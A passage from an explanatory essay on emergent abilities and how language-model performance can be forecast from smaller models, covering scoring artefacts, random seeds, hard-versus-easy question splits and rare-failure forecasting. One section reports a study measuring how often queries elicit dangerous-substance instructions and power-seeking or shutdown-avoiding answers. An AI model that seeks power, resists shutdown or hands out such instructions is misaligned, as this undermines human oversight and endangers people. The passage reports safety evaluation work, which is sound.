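Suppose four imaginary models have a p = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 chance of getting each digit right. On five-digit answers, their average number of mistakes falls steadily, from 4 to 3, 2 and 1. But the share of answers they get completely right rises from 0.03% to 1%, 8% and 33%, which looks like an ability suddenly appearing.

GPT-3's arithmetic results fit this account. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size, and with more test questions, they found that the small models' accuracy was above zero. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scores. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model gives the right option the highest probability.

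The 2022 paper had already noted that models could get better at predicting the right answer while their accuracy stayed flat. But Wei and colleagues pointed out that no one could tell from this improvement when accuracy would start to rise.

Smoother scores can also mislead. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) criticised the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities. Suppose one model always puts all its probability on the first of four options, and another gives each option 25%. If each option is right equally often, their average Brier scores are 1.5 and 0.75. The second score is better, although neither model uses the question. Du and colleagues still found some jumps under continuous scores, and these came once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. A recent survey, *Understanding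 AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all.

Chance explains some sudden jumps in performance as models grow. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition from hundreds of random starting points and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed, and the groups remained distinct under a continuous score. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, but a graph with one model per size could still jump because the next model happened to land in the better group.

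This is also relevant to U-shaped curves. In a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size because fewer models succeeded, even though the average among successful models did not fall.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found the same randomness in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs at each size. Abilities such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at different points in different runs, and on average earlier in larger models. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue the sequence, but all ten did at each of the two largest sizes. A test of one small model may therefore be a poor guide even to another run at the same size.

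### Hard and easy questions

A flat average can also hide two trends that cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks with sudden jumps, including the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They scored each answer as

−(1 − p)²

where p is the probability of the right option as a share of the total for all the options. A perfect answer scores 0, and an even guess among four options scores about −0.56. They then sorted the questions by how well the models below the jump had done on them.

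As training computation increased, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest rose, fell and then rose for good. At first the two trends roughly offset each other, so the average score hardly changed. It began to rise sharply at about the point where scores on the easiest questions stopped falling, because scores on both groups were then rising.

Wu and Lo attribute the fall in performance on hard questions to distractor tasks, as Wei, Kim and colleagues did for the Inverse Scaling Prize. One MMLU question asks where, according to the second law of thermodynamics, heat doesn't flow from and to. The right answer is "cold to hot without external energy", but the smaller models gave it an average probability of only 18%. They gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question did not contain "doesn't". Ignoring the negation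 could explain that, but not the 29% they also gave to "cold to hot ever".

The sorting may have produced part of the pattern. If models become more confident as they grow but learn nothing about the subject, their guesses will by chance favour the right option on some questions and a wrong one on others. Sorting by those same models' scores puts the first kind of question in the easy group and the second in the hard group, so the two groups' scores diverge as confidence grows. Sorting the questions with one set of models and drawing the curves with another would reduce this problem, unless all the models share the same biases. A common heuristic would also produce shared biases towards particular wrong answers.

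Wu and Lo used the two curves to forecast the jump, with a procedure they call *Slice-and-Sandwich*:

1. Divide the questions into easy, medium and hard, and keep only the models below the jump.
2. Fit one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, and extend both to larger models.
3. Average the two curves to forecast the overall score.
4. Convert that score into accuracy, using the nearly linear relation between the two in the smaller models.

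Slice-and-Sandwich was tested on MMLU, arithmetic and questions in Persian. On MMLU, it predicted the rise, which a standard S-shaped curve fitted to accuracy missed. On arithmetic, the standard curve gave a reasonable forecast but missed the acceleration that Slice-and-Sandwich predicted.

Wu and Lo already knew the outcome when they made these forecasts. They located each jump by eye in the full results and used it to decide which models counted as small. They also chose the type of curve for each group after seeing its shape. For the easy questions, they used a fifth-degree polynomial, which can bend twice but always rises or falls steeply if extended far enough. A developer with only the small models would not know whether a jump was coming or how far away it was.

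Still, splitting the questions revealed changes even though the average was flat. The same idea applies to a heuristic, but the useful split is between questions where the heuristic gives the right answer and questions where it doesn't.

### How well averages can be forecast

Results on other tasks vary widely. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with pretraining loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, it fell, changed direction, jumped, fluctuated or showed no trend. Details of the set-up also mattered. On a test of common sense, one group's models followed a clean trend, while the scores of another group's models, tested with a different number of answer choices, rose and then fell.

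The best results for averages are much more encouraging. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and fitted the formula

−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy (adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests), C is training computation, and A and α are constants for each test. They then predicted accuracy for models with up to 6.7 times as much computation as any used in the fit. Across 12 standard tests, the average error was about two percentage points. The worst was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a similar average error of 1.99% on 66 tasks, using a network that learned to forecast from other models' results, compared with 3.56% for standard curves.

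Krajewski and colleagues left out models that scored less than five points above chance, so their method needs an ability to have appeared already. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to use weaker models. They made each problem easier by showing the model part of a worked solution, or by mixing in the predictions of a stronger model. With enough help, even models that normally scored near zero solved some problems. Accuracy rose smoothly with both the amount of help H and the model's scale C, roughly following an S-shaped curve in

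β₁C + β₂H + β₃

where the β's are constants. Extra help therefore has much the same effect as extra scale. Once the constants are known from small models with help, setting H to zero gives a forecast for a large model without it.

They used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict the GSM8K accuracy of a model trained with a thousand times as much computation. Their prediction was within three percentage points of the actual 25.9%, while a standard curve's prediction was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, hints reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

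Later training can make a forecast based on pretraining inaccurate. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the best accuracy that models reach with a given amount of pretraining computation, then checked the estimates on later releases. The estimates remained largely accurate on four of six tasks, but in mathematics newer models kept reaching higher scores with the same amount of pretraining.

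A developer could reasonably argue that forecasts like these are good enough. If the test questions resemble those users will ask, the average error rate is the failure rate users will experience, whatever happens inside the model. Errors that occur only in rare contexts add little to that rate. Average performance is also related to deeper abilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on earlier evidence that models with the same pretraining loss on the same data tend to have the same abilities, even when their sizes and designs differ. The developer can also test the large model once it exists.

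The argument assumes that the test resembles actual use, and that models with similar average scores behave similarly in unusual cases. The 100 copies of BERT in the first section give us reason to doubt the second assumption, because they scored nearly the same on the standard test but very differently on swapped sentences.

### The same test score in a different setting

An invented example shows what goes wrong when the test does not resemble actual use. Suppose one model has masked a heuristic and another has lost it altogether. In the first model, some cue in the context triggers the correction. That model makes the old error 60% of the time without the cue and never with it. Neither model makes any other errors.

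| | Contexts without the cue | Errors if masked | Errors if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Deployment | 20% | 12% | 0% |

The masked model's error rate is 60% of the share of contexts without the cue, so it grows twentyfold between the test and deployment even though the model hasn't changed.

The test would often fail to tell the two models apart, because the masked model has a 55% chance of making no errors on 100 randomly drawn questions (0.994¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55). A forecast of average accuracy would work no better, since the difference of 0.6 points is less than a third of the typical error in the Apple study.

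Reuse, where a model's better method depends on parts of the heuristic, would be harder to put in the table because the model might make no errors in either setting. A developer who then tried to train those parts away could damage the better method.

### Forecasting rare failures

A masked error that seldom shows up in testing is one kind of rare failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues used small tests to predict rare failures among far more queries. A query that produces a safe answer once may produce a harmful one on another try, so they measured each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the behaviour being studied. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of queries.

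They converted each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assumed that among the riskiest queries

log(1/n) = aψ + b

where ψ is the score that only one query in n exceeds, and a and b are constants fitted to the ten highest scores in the test. In practice, −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 1%. Then −log p has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. If it falls by a third again, to 3.07, the riskiest query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 4.6%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13%.

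Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole distribution. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The method also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with an average error of 0.05 in the highest probability.

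These forecasts cover more queries to the same model, not queries to a larger model. They also assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the sources differ. In the invented example, a developer could use the method to learn that a few test queries were risky, but not that such queries would become 20 times as common.

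### Which small-model tests would carry over

The example suggests measuring the error rate separately in contexts with and without the cue. The 60% error rate with the cue is a property of the model, while the 1% and 20% are how often the cue appears in each setting. A developer could measure the error rate with the cue at several model sizes, extrapolate to the larger model, and multiply the result by an estimate of how often the cue will appear. No study described here has tested this procedure on a masked heuristic, and it works only if someone has identified the cue.

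It would also help to track the heuristic's answer alongside the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that the right answer's probability is usually predictable, but accuracy also depends on the probabilities of particular wrong answers. On one science test, the log probability of the right answer correlated strongly (above 0.75) with training computation for about 90% of the questions. When they measured its probability relative to the other options, the correlation was that strong for only 40%. If the right answer's probability rises from 2% to 10% while that of the heuristic's answer rises from 1% to 20%, the right answer has become five times as likely, but the wrong one is now more likely still. A researcher tracking the gap between the two probabilities would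 see this shift developing before accuracy changed.

Varying a misleading cue gives similar warning, and paired tests can check that a model isn't merely favouring one answer. For the two GPT-OSS models in the car wash experiment, how much the need to bring the car shifted one model was a better guide to the other than its answer was. In the Qwen3 family, this shift shrank as the models grew, so a developer would need to test several sizes to see a trend.

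Small models also need repeated runs and careful training. In 2026, Lourie and colleagues found that even models with 4 million parameters follow a scaling law for loss, but they could not see the law when they tried only four training settings at each size. They needed 256 settings to estimate it accurately. An error in a single, poorly tuned small model could come from its training settings or its random starting point and disappear for reasons unrelated to size.

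Findings about a small model's internal parts are less likely to carry over to a larger model, because it is a different network. The method for choosing between names did carry over between sizes of Pythia. But disabling the shared heads hurt BERT's better method, while in GPT-2 it sometimes hurt and sometimes helped. A developer could use a result like BERT's to decide what to look for in the larger model, but would have to repeat the ablation there.

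If a small model never makes the error, that is only weak evidence that a larger one won't. The small model may not yet have learned the material that leads to the error, such as the quotations in Memo Trap.
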